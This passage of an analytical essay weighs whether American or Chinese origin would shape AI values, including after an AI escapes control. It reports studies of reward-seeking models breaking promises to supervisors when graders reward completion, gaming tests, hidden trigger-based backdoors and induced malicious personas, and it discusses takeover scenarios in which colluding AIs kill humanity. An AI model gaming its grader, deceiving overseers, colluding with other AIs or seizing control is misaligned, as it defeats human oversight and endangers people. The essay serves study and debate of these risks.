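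### Whether national values come from pretraining or post-training

Bladon and Bent argue that models' favouritism between countries comes from post-training, although people often assume that national leanings come from pretraining text. Alibaba's base model, which they say learned mainly from Chinese text, was neutral about China, but the finished model wasn't. They caution that a base model may have preferences that don't show when it is forced to choose between two letters, and that post-training may only teach it to answer in a way that shows them. They also can't tell whether Alibaba intended the change.

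Other researchers have found values in models much earlier in training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured which side documents in the training data took on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, and compared these positions with the models' positions. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the one model with data available from every stage, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Each correlation is based on only eight issues and English text, and doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' positions.

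Pretraining can also leave differences that identical post-training doesn't remove. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are built from pretrained language models and score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, shaping what it learns. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Meta's Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same examples of human preferences. The researchers traced the difference back to the pretrained models. Meta and Google are both American, so base models can have different leanings for reasons unrelated to nationality.

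Governments can influence pretraining too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found state-coordinated media in publicly available training text and ran pretraining experiments to test its effects. In two audits of commercial models, also described in the paper, questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. American companies also train on Chinese web pages, so this influence can reach their models.

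These findings fit together if pretraining gives a model a broad outlook and a store of associations, while post-training determines which of them it expresses and how strongly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how a small imbalance in post-training could become a large one. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually disagree, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. On the subjects the training covered, models that answered directly exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples were Democratic, more than 70% of these models' answers were too. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions the training had not covered.

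If this holds for national opinions, a developer could unintentionally produce a strongly patriotic model by hiring annotators who mostly share one view of the world. When the models in this experiment reasoned before answering, they returned close to the original proportions, which may be related to Qwen's weaker preference for China when it reasoned first.

### Why American and Chinese models are so similar

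American and Chinese developers train on much of the same text. Haslett and colleagues note that about half of the text on the web is in English, and developers want as much text as they can get. Ceron and colleagues found that the political positions in different training collections were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, even when the collections had no planned overlap. However, all the collections were mainly in English, so the result can't show how different a collection mainly in Chinese would be.

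Shared text could also explain why models from both countries favour American products. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini favoured American companies and institutions by odds of around 7 to 1 or more. DeepSeek also favoured them, but less strongly. The preference persisted for electric cars, where Chinese makers such as BYD are among the leaders. The likely reason is that American brands appear so often in the online text used for training that models overrate their importance.

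Chinese models may also have learned directly from American ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". OpenAI alleged in early 2025 that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models this way, and DeepSeek's models have sometimes identified themselves as GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of teacher models to lean towards opposite sides on party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections of pronoun puzzles, multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics. None of the questions required an opinion, but student models trained on the answers still moved apart in the same direction as their teachers in every combination the researchers tried. This happened even when the student came from a different family of models, though the effect was weakest in Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese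 company that trains its model on an American model's answers to mathematics problems could therefore import some of the American model's opinions.

The experiment shows that values can spread through distillation, but the teachers had deliberately one-sided opinions and the students were very small, so it does not show how much distillation contributes to the similarity between today's models. It also does not explain why the American teachers lean American. Part of the reason may be that American laboratories commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and developers everywhere have borrowed their methods. Haslett and colleagues point out that harmlessness closely resembles "care" in the moral foundations survey. Americans and models rated care above everything else, while Chinese participants rated it as average. A Chinese developer who adopts the standard method for making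 a chatbot safe may also be adopting an American ranking of moral concerns.

How long the similarity lasts depends on which of these causes matters most. Developers in both countries will probably keep training on the English-language web, because nothing else offers as much text. American companies could make distillation harder by restricting access to their models. The post-training recipe is the easiest to change, since a developer can replace it without repeating pretraining. Xu and colleagues have already steered models towards their set of Chinese values, and found that the change carried over between languages. If Beijing wanted models with more distinctively Chinese values, developers might need only months to provide them.

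## Whether such values would survive in an AI that escapes control

An AI capable of escaping will probably have gone through far more training than any model that researchers have surveyed, and after escaping it could retrain itself. Whatever it picked up from American or Chinese text would have to last through all of that. Someone who thinks the builder's nation matters even after a takeover therefore has to defend five claims:

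1. An AI absorbs human values in training.
2. Those values survive later training and any changes the AI makes to itself.
3. They still guide the AI when nobody can stop it.
4. They differ according to which nation built it.
5. The difference changes what happens to people.

If any of these five claims is false, *E*, the difference that the builder's nation makes after an escape, is about zero. Even if each claim is plausible, it can be unlikely that all of them are true. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

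Even a 3% chance may matter to a pessimist. If the risk of disaster is 95%, *E*, the difference between the two nations after an escape, has nineteen times the weight of *D*, the difference when humans stay in charge. A 3% chance that *E* is as large as *D* would then count for about three-fifths as much as all the cases without a disaster. These numbers are invented, and an effect that large is a generous assumption, but the number of steps in the argument is not enough reason to dismiss it.

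Hardly anyone disputes that models learn what people value, since a model that couldn't predict what people praise and condemn would be bad at predicting text. It is harder to say whether a model also cares about those things. The claim that models from different nations have different values is doubtful for today's models, which mostly agree across countries on private morality and differ mainly on politics. Most of the argument, though, is about whether such values would survive in an AI that escapes control.

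### Characters learned from text

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he thinks most of the sophisticated behaviour in current models comes from characters they play. A model trained on a large part of the internet can imitate many kinds of people, and post-training gets it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. Evans's current guess is that there is no alien agent hidden underneath with plans of its own. If he is right, an escaped AI might still behave like a character put together from human writing.

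His evidence comes from experiments in which a little extra training changed a model's whole character. When his team trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, the model also began to deceive people, give malicious advice and, in one example, praise the Nazis. Evans suggests that the model took on the more likely character, because pretraining text contains many people who are bad in general and almost nobody who sabotages Python code but is otherwise good. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

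In another experiment, the team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer and soup, that together fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political aims, although the team had kept politics out of the training data. The same method worked with American presidents, including early ones who appear much less often online. A government could presumably use it to give a model the outlook of a national hero, and a filter that checked the examples one at a time would flag none of them.

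Values that come as part of a character should be less fragile than a list of separate rules, because the model can work out how such a person would act in situations it wasn't trained for. But a character that can be displaced by training on 90 facts about soup and music isn't very stable.

Retraining can also hide a character without removing it. Evans's team trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes were poisonous, and the model behaved normally unless a question involved the sea. Asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An AI could likewise hold its builders' values in every situation they tested but lose them in a new one, and no developer can fully test how an AI behaves after a real escape.

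Developers can try to train good character more deeply. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations. One small open model improved on tests unlike its training, and prompts designed to make it play a bad character had less effect. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

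### Training that rewards success

Most reinforcement learning rewards something simpler than good character, such as a program that passes its tests. Models often find ways to pass without doing the work. Evans thinks this could be an exception to his view, because it could come from a drive for reward that never became part of the assistant's character. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in current models increasingly looks like a drive to do well in training and tests. An AI with such a drive might know all about human values but use that knowledge only to predict what will get a good score.

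A reward-seeker is hard to recognise because, whenever good behaviour earns the reward, it behaves just like a model that wants to do what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that described a world where the automated grader scores one style of code higher and users prefer another. They trained a second copy of each on similar documents with the two styles swapped.

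Both copies then wrote code. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to choose one. If *R* is how often a model uses a given style, the grader's influence is

*R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law replaced the users. The grader's influence generally grew during training, while the balance among the other parties changed comparatively little.

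Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. In each version of the invented world, the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders wanted the other.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
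|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. So training had left the model able to be honest but made its honesty depend much more on the reward. That is a bad sign for values in an escaped AI, which may no longer have a grader to reward it.

The method passed a sensible check, in which models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party sided with that party on short programming tasks. But the main results cover only coding and a few related tests, in a single family of models that is no longer new. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model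 more interested in reward, but it doesn't always.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations developed a mathematical framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind them. They checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, an AI can do each task either with a trick suited to that task or by working out what the grader wants. If it trains on only one kind of task, training can easily favor the trick. With a thousand kinds, the AI practices each trick mostly on its own kind of task, but it can practice thinking about the grader on all of them. In the simulations, reward-seeking started out very rare but still became dominant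 once the training was varied enough. This result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The post calls some of the model's other assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them.

If training on a variety of tasks favours reward-seeking, the case for inherited values is weaker, because developers in both countries have good reason to train their AI on as many kinds of task as they can.

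### Values that don't affect the score

Training might still leave some values alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. Take a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let *w* be the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. In one round of training, the average level of the trait changes by

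Cov(*w*, *s*)

the covariance between the two. The trait spreads if answers that show it tend to earn more reward, even when the grader never looks for it. In a simulation with one fixed way of giving rewards, traits that happened to go with good answers became more common and traits that went with bad answers became rarer.

In an invented example, half of a model's answers defer to authority, and these pass a coding test 60% of the time, while the others pass 40% of the time. If training scales each kind of answer by its pass rate, the deferential share rises to 60% after one round, even though the grader checks only whether the program runs. If both kinds passed equally often, the share would stay at 50%.

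A model's opinions on divorce or Taiwan have no obvious effect on whether its code runs. Heavy training on coding could therefore leave such national opinions roughly unchanged while making the model less honest, because training can reward a false claim that the work is finished. The traits that distinguish an American AI from a Chinese one might then outlast the traits that would make either safe.

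Small initial differences between models may also grow during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning influence those it ends up with. In principle, an American and a Chinese model could differ more after identical training than before it. This result comes from another toy model, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs with national values.

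### An AI that can change itself

People sometimes argue that a capable AI would protect its values, since an AI that cares about something would expect the future to contain less of it if the AI stopped caring. This argument is strongest for values the AI still endorses after thinking about them. It might see its other values as leftovers from training and remove them, much as people try to get rid of prejudices they grew up with.

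Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that an AI would not keep any concern for people. Even if a young AI had picked up a wish for free people to get what they want, they mostly wouldn't expect that wish to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. They offer this as a guess in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and give no experiment to support it.

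A small experiment bears indirectly on whether such values would survive. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 2 billion weights, choose its own rewards during reinforcement learning. After each answer, the model scored itself from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what deserved a high score. In half of the 60 runs, the prompt also included a statement that the model could use this chance to shape itself.

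All the runs began with the same model and the same questions in the same order, yet each produced a model that behaved differently. One version claimed to have human-like feelings, another said it loved the universe, and another became a loyal supporter of the Party. One learned to get top marks by saying that its draft deserved them. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, its answers ranged from Llama-3, an American model, to the Guardian Angel of China.

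Zhong calls this a toy project, and such a small model probably had few settled values to protect. A capable AI would presumably change itself more carefully. The Party loyalist suggests that something Chinese in the model could resurface and grow when the model controls its own training. But one starting point led to 60 different endings, so chance may matter more than nationality. Running the same test many times on an American model would show whether its endings were noticeably different.

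### With nobody left to stop it

An AI that kept its values through all this might still ignore them after a takeover. As long as people can retrain an AI or switch it off, it has a reason to behave decently, even if it doesn't care about people. After a takeover, that reason disappears. The firm prohibitions that Carl Shulman hopes to train could limit how an AI takes power, but an AI that never lied or stole could still place no value on people.

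A reward-seeker is particularly hard to predict once it escapes control. Højmark and colleagues note that without a grader, the approval it was pursuing is undefined. It might try to seize the system that produces rewards, in which case it would make little difference who had built that system. If it had pleased graders only to protect some other goal, it would turn to that goal.

*Physics of RL* raises a gentler possibility in the discussion below the post: the AI might ask what a good grader would reward if one were there. It would have to imagine that grader, and would probably base it on the graders it had known. Even long after the Chinese state had gone, a Chinese-built AI might picture a grader that punished any challenge to that state. So even an AI that cared only about reward could keep some of its builder's standards. This is speculation, though researchers could begin to test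 it by telling models trained in each country that all grading had ended and comparing what they did.

### Whether partly human values would help anyone

It is tempting to think that an AI with slightly human values would give people a slightly good future. If a thousandth of what it wants is what humanity wants, perhaps people get a thousandth of the universe, which would be far more than they have now. Yudkowsky and Soares think this confuses two kinds of AI. Let *H* stand for everything people value and *A* for the AI's other aims. An AI that gave humanity a small weight would try to maximise something like

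0.999*A* + 0.001*H*

Once extra resources did little more to satisfy *A*, the AI would spend some on *H*, and people might live very well on that. But partial success in training could produce an AI that values *H* with something missing, and one omission can do a lot of harm when an AI is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close to human values could almost certainly also keep the AI from acting before they had finished.

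A more likely omission could occur in an AI that has learned from billions of chats to value conversation that feels human, full of curiosity, jokes and thanks. The AI would be kind to people as long as only they could provide this. It would remember their birthdays and worry when they stopped writing, and surveys of its values would find it warm and sociable.

Suppose an AI cares about conversation, and perhaps nothing else, but never learned to value the people having it. If it takes over, it can build whatever it likes. Living people need food and sleep, and they often want to talk to someone other than the AI. If the resources needed to keep one person alive could run 1,000 artificial partners, each of which talks three times as much, the AI would get 3,000 times as much conversation by replacing that person. It could do this without having a grudge against anyone.

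An AI built in the United States might like informal chats in English about people's feelings, while one built in China might like courteous conversations in Mandarin about family. The conversations would sound quite different, but neither future would include any people. So values could survive and differ by nation without changing what happens to anyone.

The difference in values would matter to people only if it concerned how the AI treats them, such as whether it is acceptable to kill them or to change them without asking. Developers in both countries try to teach their models that murder is wrong. If this training worked in one country and failed in the other, which country had controlled the AI would matter enormously after an escape, though because of better training methods more than national culture.

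Even a concern for people could go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" and grants every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. Another gives all animals nearly equal weight and builds a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. A third holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In the third future, people would survive, and which nation built the AI could matter very much, because people might live indefinitely under American or Chinese ideas from the 2020s about religion, family and who may criticise the authorities.

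Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest against an AI that searches for the best possible arrangement of the world and puts it in place. An AI that had grown attached to particular people, or felt bound by promises, might leave them alone even if it could imagine something it liked better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who love nature would still remove its agonising parasites if they could, so an AI that loved humanity would probably want to change humanity too. That is a good reason to worry about what an AI's care would involve, but it doesn't show that the changes would have to be terrible. They have shown that partly human values don't guarantee a good future, but it is much less clear how often one would happen anyway.

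Some people think a future without humans could still have value. The AI, or other minds it created, might be conscious, enjoy their existence and care about one another. An AI that had learned to value curiosity and friendship from human writing might be more likely to create such minds. If happiness matters wherever it occurs, such a future would have some value.

How much credit this future deserves depends on whether the AI values happiness itself or only its outward signs. The artificial partners in the example might feel nothing, or might suffer while producing cheerful sentences, and an AI that wanted only the sentences would have no reason to check. People who stayed in control could also choose to create happy artificial minds, so this future should be compared with that possibility as well as with an empty universe. Ryan Greenblatt worries that long-term aims might encourage an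 AI to seek power. That worry applies here too, because an AI with more humane ambitions might rule better after a takeover but also have more reason to attempt one. The builder's nation would matter to this kind of value only if training in one country made an AI more likely to care about conscious minds. Surveys of models' national values have instead asked about marriage, authority and foreign policy.

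### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario about a race between an American AI company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. It has two endings and follows the companies' AIs after they escape human control. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, and DeepCent's AI is misaligned too.

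By 2029, both countries have frightening new weapons, and their AIs help them negotiate a peace treaty that is really a deal between the AIs. The AIs replace themselves with a shared successor, Consensus-1, whose values are a compromise between their own. The robot economy grows until people are in its way, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The nation that built each AI makes no difference to the people in this story, because neither AI had goals that required living humans. A stronger China might have given DeepCent's AI a better share of the compromise, but people would have gained nothing from it.

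The builder still influences what happens afterwards. The robots remake the Earth as Agent-4 wanted, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe human-like creatures, related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves, who sit in offices all day and approve of everything the AI does. These creatures satisfy drives left over from Agent-4's training. Agent-4 is much like the AI that wanted conversation, except that it wanted approval. Little about this outcome is distinctly American, and a Chinese company that trained its AI to seek approval might have ended up with the same creatures.

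AIs could also divide resources without merging their goals. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a treaty gives the American and Chinese AIs fixed shares of the resources in space. With such a division, each AI could follow its own values within its share, so any values it had inherited from its builders would be more visible than in a compromise.

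These scenarios aren't evidence about whether inherited values would survive, because the AIs' goals in them are invented. But a small change to the race ending shows how a surviving value might matter. If DeepCent's AI had kept a firm aversion to killing people and Agent-4 had not, DeepCent's AI could have made the safety of the Earth a condition of their deal. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so Agent-4 would have given up very little by agreeing. Americans would then have survived because a Chinese company had taught its AI this aversion.

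## How much outcomes would differ between American and Chinese control

If an AI obeys its operator or serves a state, people still decide what it does, and who those people are can matter enormously. Nobody can measure how differently the American and Chinese governments would use such an AI, so any comparison has to rely on history, a few opinion surveys and arguments from how the two systems work. On balance these favour American control, mainly because Americans can remove a bad leader, but that advantage shrinks if AI allows a leader to stay in power despite efforts to remove them.

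### Leaders who can be replaced

Voters, courts, a free press and many independent organisations check an American president's power, while the Chinese Communist Party has far more control over their equivalents in China. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects the American checks to encourage responsible decisions in a government AI project, and perhaps to stop someone from seizing power with an early system.

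The checks also let a country change course. Another participant thinks that if AI put most people out of work, American politics would shift quickly, perhaps towards a state that paid everyone an income and still called itself capitalist. Americans would probably have a few elections to choose this before anyone could make the existing arrangement permanent. China made an equally large change when it adopted markets while still calling itself socialist, but only after Mao died. A ruler whose AI kept enforcing his wishes after his death could prevent that kind of change.

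Democracies also have a better record on mass violence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The count includes only intentional killing, so it leaves out about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in the famines of British India. According to the paper, China's leaders have also long since replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism. The tally is therefore good evidence of what unchecked rulers can do, but weaker evidence of what China's present leaders would do.

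### Taiwan, Korea and the role of culture

This argument doesn't depend on any claim about Chinese culture. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) points to Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, and concludes that the party's system of government matters more than "Chinese values". Taiwan's history supports this, since the island spent about forty years under military rule before it became a democracy. Korea is another example. It split only in the middle of the twentieth century, but South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer than North Koreans, and vastly freer, according to the study that counted the deaths from mass violence.

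Surveys of ordinary people are consistent with this. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cites a 2011 study by Christian Welzel that compared support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression in 87 countries. Japan ranked above the United States and Britain. The gap between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant after Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge.

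Taiwan and South Korea are small, rich American allies, so they can't show how a democratic China would behave as a great power. But if institutions explain most of the difference between American and Chinese control, that difference depends on the institutions each country has now. The United States would lose most of its advantage if it stopped holding real elections.

### A utilitarian case for American control

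OscarD isn't American and wondered whether preferring America was just a result of having American friends. To check, OscarD considered the question from a fairly utilitarian point of view, where the aim is to maximize the total welfare of everyone who ever lives.

Some of the usual objections to Chinese control are weaker on this view. OscarD expects that if the party controlled the future, nearly all of the trillions of people in it would be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the state might assimilate minorities by force. Today's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans, though "deeply tragic", would then make little difference to the overall outcome. A superintelligent planner could avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward and might come close to matching a free market. OscarD tentatively concludes that the average person would live fairly well.

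OscarD still prefers America, because the best possible futures may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. In recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD has the impression that most of these changes began in the West. A society that lets people argue for strange ideas is more likely to discover new moral ones. The difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous for a civilisation spread across the universe.

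Several of these steps depend on OscarD's own ethics:

- **Adding up welfare.** Only someone who judges the future by its total can treat persecution as a small item. OscarD accepts that Chinese control looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.
- **Counting everyone who might ever live.** The astronomical gap comes from trillions of future beings. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today would compare ordinary things like income, health and freedom, and might find a much smaller gap.
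- **Judging what counts as moral progress.** OscarD gives the West credit because utilitarianism, concern for animals and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, are more common there. A Confucian who judged societies by how well parents, children and rulers did their duty might rank the two countries differently.

The claim that open argument improves moral views depends less on OscarD's ethics. A Confucian or a Christian could also want a society where people are free to point out their rulers' mistakes.

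### The survey about eternal punishment

A commenter on OscarD's post objected that some moral views OscarD would find appalling are also more common in the West, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. But the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that this belief is more common in China, even though most Chinese people are atheist or agnostic.

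The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed attention checks and met other conditions. They asked whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The researchers counted people as consistent supporters only if they agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

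Between 11 and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similarly worded questions gave slightly lower figures. In a reply below OscarD's post, one of the researchers put the range across such questions at about 16 to 19% for China and 10 to 14% for the United States.

There is good reason to doubt the size of that gap, because the researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one website, Prolific, and the Chinese sample through another, Positly. The choice of website can change who answers. Among Americans, 39% of those on Prolific were atheist or agnostic, compared with only about 14% of those on Positly. Part of the gap between the countries could therefore come from the use of different websites.

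Careless answers are another problem. Before the researchers removed unreliable respondents, a quarter of the Chinese sample said that at least 58% of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, the top quarter said at least 10%. One commenter suspects that the Chinese sample is still noisier than the American one because it needed so much cleaning. Someone answering at random would count as a consistent supporter only about 4% of the time, so random guessing can't explain the Chinese figure. But people who rush through a survey don't always guess at random, and some may have thought the question asked whether they disapproved of evil people. A stricter filter, which left 748 respondents, gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

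Even if the gap is real, we can infer little from it about what either government would do. Only a minority in each country held these views, and neither country picks its leaders at random from the public. It may matter more that such views exist in every country surveyed, because one person with such views could do terrible harm with an AI that obeyed every order.

### If an American leader refused to leave

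The argument from replaceable leaders depends on Americans still being able to replace their leaders. Loyal AI soldiers and police could make any ruler very hard to remove. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in their own country, including the courts and legislature meant to restrain them.

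Elections also bring their own danger, since they regularly hand power to someone new and it takes only one winner who won't give it back. Let *e* be the chance that an American leader becomes impossible to remove, and suppose that such a leader would be about as bad as a Chinese one. The controller effect then shrinks to

(1 − *e*) × its original size

If the chance of an American dictatorship emerging were 2% at each presidential election, *e* would reach about 18% after ten elections, and about four-fifths of the effect would remain. At 10% per election, only about a third would remain. Nobody knows the real figure, but an American dictatorship would have to be quite likely to remove most of the difference between the two countries.

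A ruler seeking total control would also face fewer obstacles in China than in the United States. An authoritarian ruler mostly has to strengthen existing institutions, while a would-be American dictator has to defeat courts, states, a legislature and a public that expects another election. A participant in the debate adds that any group keeping a superintelligence for itself would need AI researchers who were willing to do something plainly illegal, trusted one another completely and never told anyone.

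That obstacle could disappear if AI replaced the researchers. Another participant suggests that a chief executive could order existing AIs to make their successors secretly loyal. America's advantage is therefore most secure while seizing power still requires many people's help.

### Whether the leader matters more than the nation

Some people think the question puts too much weight on countries. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* says people differ more within countries than between them, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that shared its models more freely than its leading American rivals. Another thinks a superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the differences between human political systems trivial. Accidents of culture and individual psychology might matter more, since neither *The Communist Manifesto* nor *The Federalist Papers* was written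 with such a being in mind.

The participant who mentioned DeepSeek accepts that individual differences can average out in large groups such as bureaucracies. A hundred random Americans writing rules for an AI would probably put more weight on political self-determination and less on unity than a hundred random Chinese people would.

How much this averaging matters depends on how many people share power. Suppose American decision-makers would on average produce a future *d* points better than Chinese ones, and individuals in each country vary around their average with a standard deviation of *σ*. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the chance that a randomly chosen American does better than a randomly chosen Chinese person is

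Φ(*d* / (*σ*√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With invented figures of 10 for *d* and 20 for *σ*, the chance is about 64%. If a hundred people in each country had equal and independent influence, *σ* for the group would fall to 2 and the American group would almost always do better. The average gap is 10 points in both cases, but the country is a poor guide to the result when one person decides everything.

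Another participant in the debate points out, however, that neither Google's employees nor Chinese party officials are a random sample of their country's people. Officials who owe their jobs to one leader may also all make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them could add little to the leader's own judgment.

One participant who favours American control rates President Trump's character poorly. The participant gives Xi Jinping some credit for wanting to improve ordinary people's lives, but holds the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong against him. This participant prefers America because of the rule of law and elections. If an AI that could entrench a ruler arrives before Trump's term ends in January 2029, someone who trusts American institutions but not Trump has to hope that the institutions are strong enough to restrain him.

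### Whether a secure ruler would repress less

Governments often censor and imprison people because they fear losing power. OscarD suggests that if everyone knew an AI-backed government was impossible to overthrow, its leaders might tolerate more protest and dissent. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned to violence, so the police would have less reason to worry about what people said.

OscarD isn't confident about this, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when they were secure. Freedom of speech is also worth less if speech can't change the government. And while AI might reduce a ruler's need for repression, it would also make repression much easier, so total repression could rise or fall.

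Rulers can also repress people because they have firm ideas about how people should live, even when they have nothing to fear. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* mentions Xi's campaigns against video games and boy bands, which he seems to consider decadent, though a teenager playing video games doesn't threaten the party. A ruler with this motive has no reason to stop when he feels safe, and a perfectly obedient AI would let him enforce his ideas in every home.

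### Whether modest goodwill would be enough

A more hopeful argument is that great wealth would make kindness almost free. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger, a selfish ruler who gave away 1% of it would be giving ten times what the world produces today. The AI could also suggest good ways to help and carry them out. Most people wish others at least slightly well, so perhaps most American and Chinese leaders would do a tolerable job.

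This seems right for leaders who are merely selfish. But some people actively want others to suffer, and giving them more power makes things worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". Fanatics may also refuse compromises that would require them to give up little, because they see any bargain with an enemy as a betrayal. The argument therefore depends on keeping a small number of very dangerous people out of power. A country with working elections has more chances to do that, though voters can also choose such a person.

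A ruler who wishes people well may also refuse to give them money. One participant in the online debate expects China to share AI's wealth more fairly than America, where wages have stagnated while the richest have grown much richer. The participant thinks fair sharing matters at least a hundred times more than free speech. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and that China has been reluctant to give consumers money during recessions. An American government might leave most of the wealth with the owners of AI companies, so neither country's record guarantees that people would share in it.

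If there is enough for everyone, the two countries might differ little in food, housing and medicine. They would differ more in freedoms that money can't buy, such as criticising the government, practising a religion it dislikes or voting it out.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say AI is for

Chinese officials describe AI as being for the whole world. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls it "an international public good that benefits humanity". The plan's principles include serving the people, respecting sovereignty and keeping AI safe and controllable. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson quoted in KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*, promises "AI for good and for all".

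Chinese scholars make similar points. In *AI for good, co-creating the future*, Chen describes China's approach as "people-centered" and wants people in every country to benefit more fairly. *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, rejects using AI governance to contain a rival. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025) explains that the Chinese plan treats AI mainly as infrastructure for use across industry, government and society.

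These are serious aims, and a government that pursued them could do a lot of good. But they concern international cooperation, and they leave open what Chinese citizens could do if the party's idea of serving the people were wrong. Similarly, respect for sovereignty may reassure an African president that Beijing won't use AI to change how he governs, but it does not protect the people he imprisons.

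### The view from other countries

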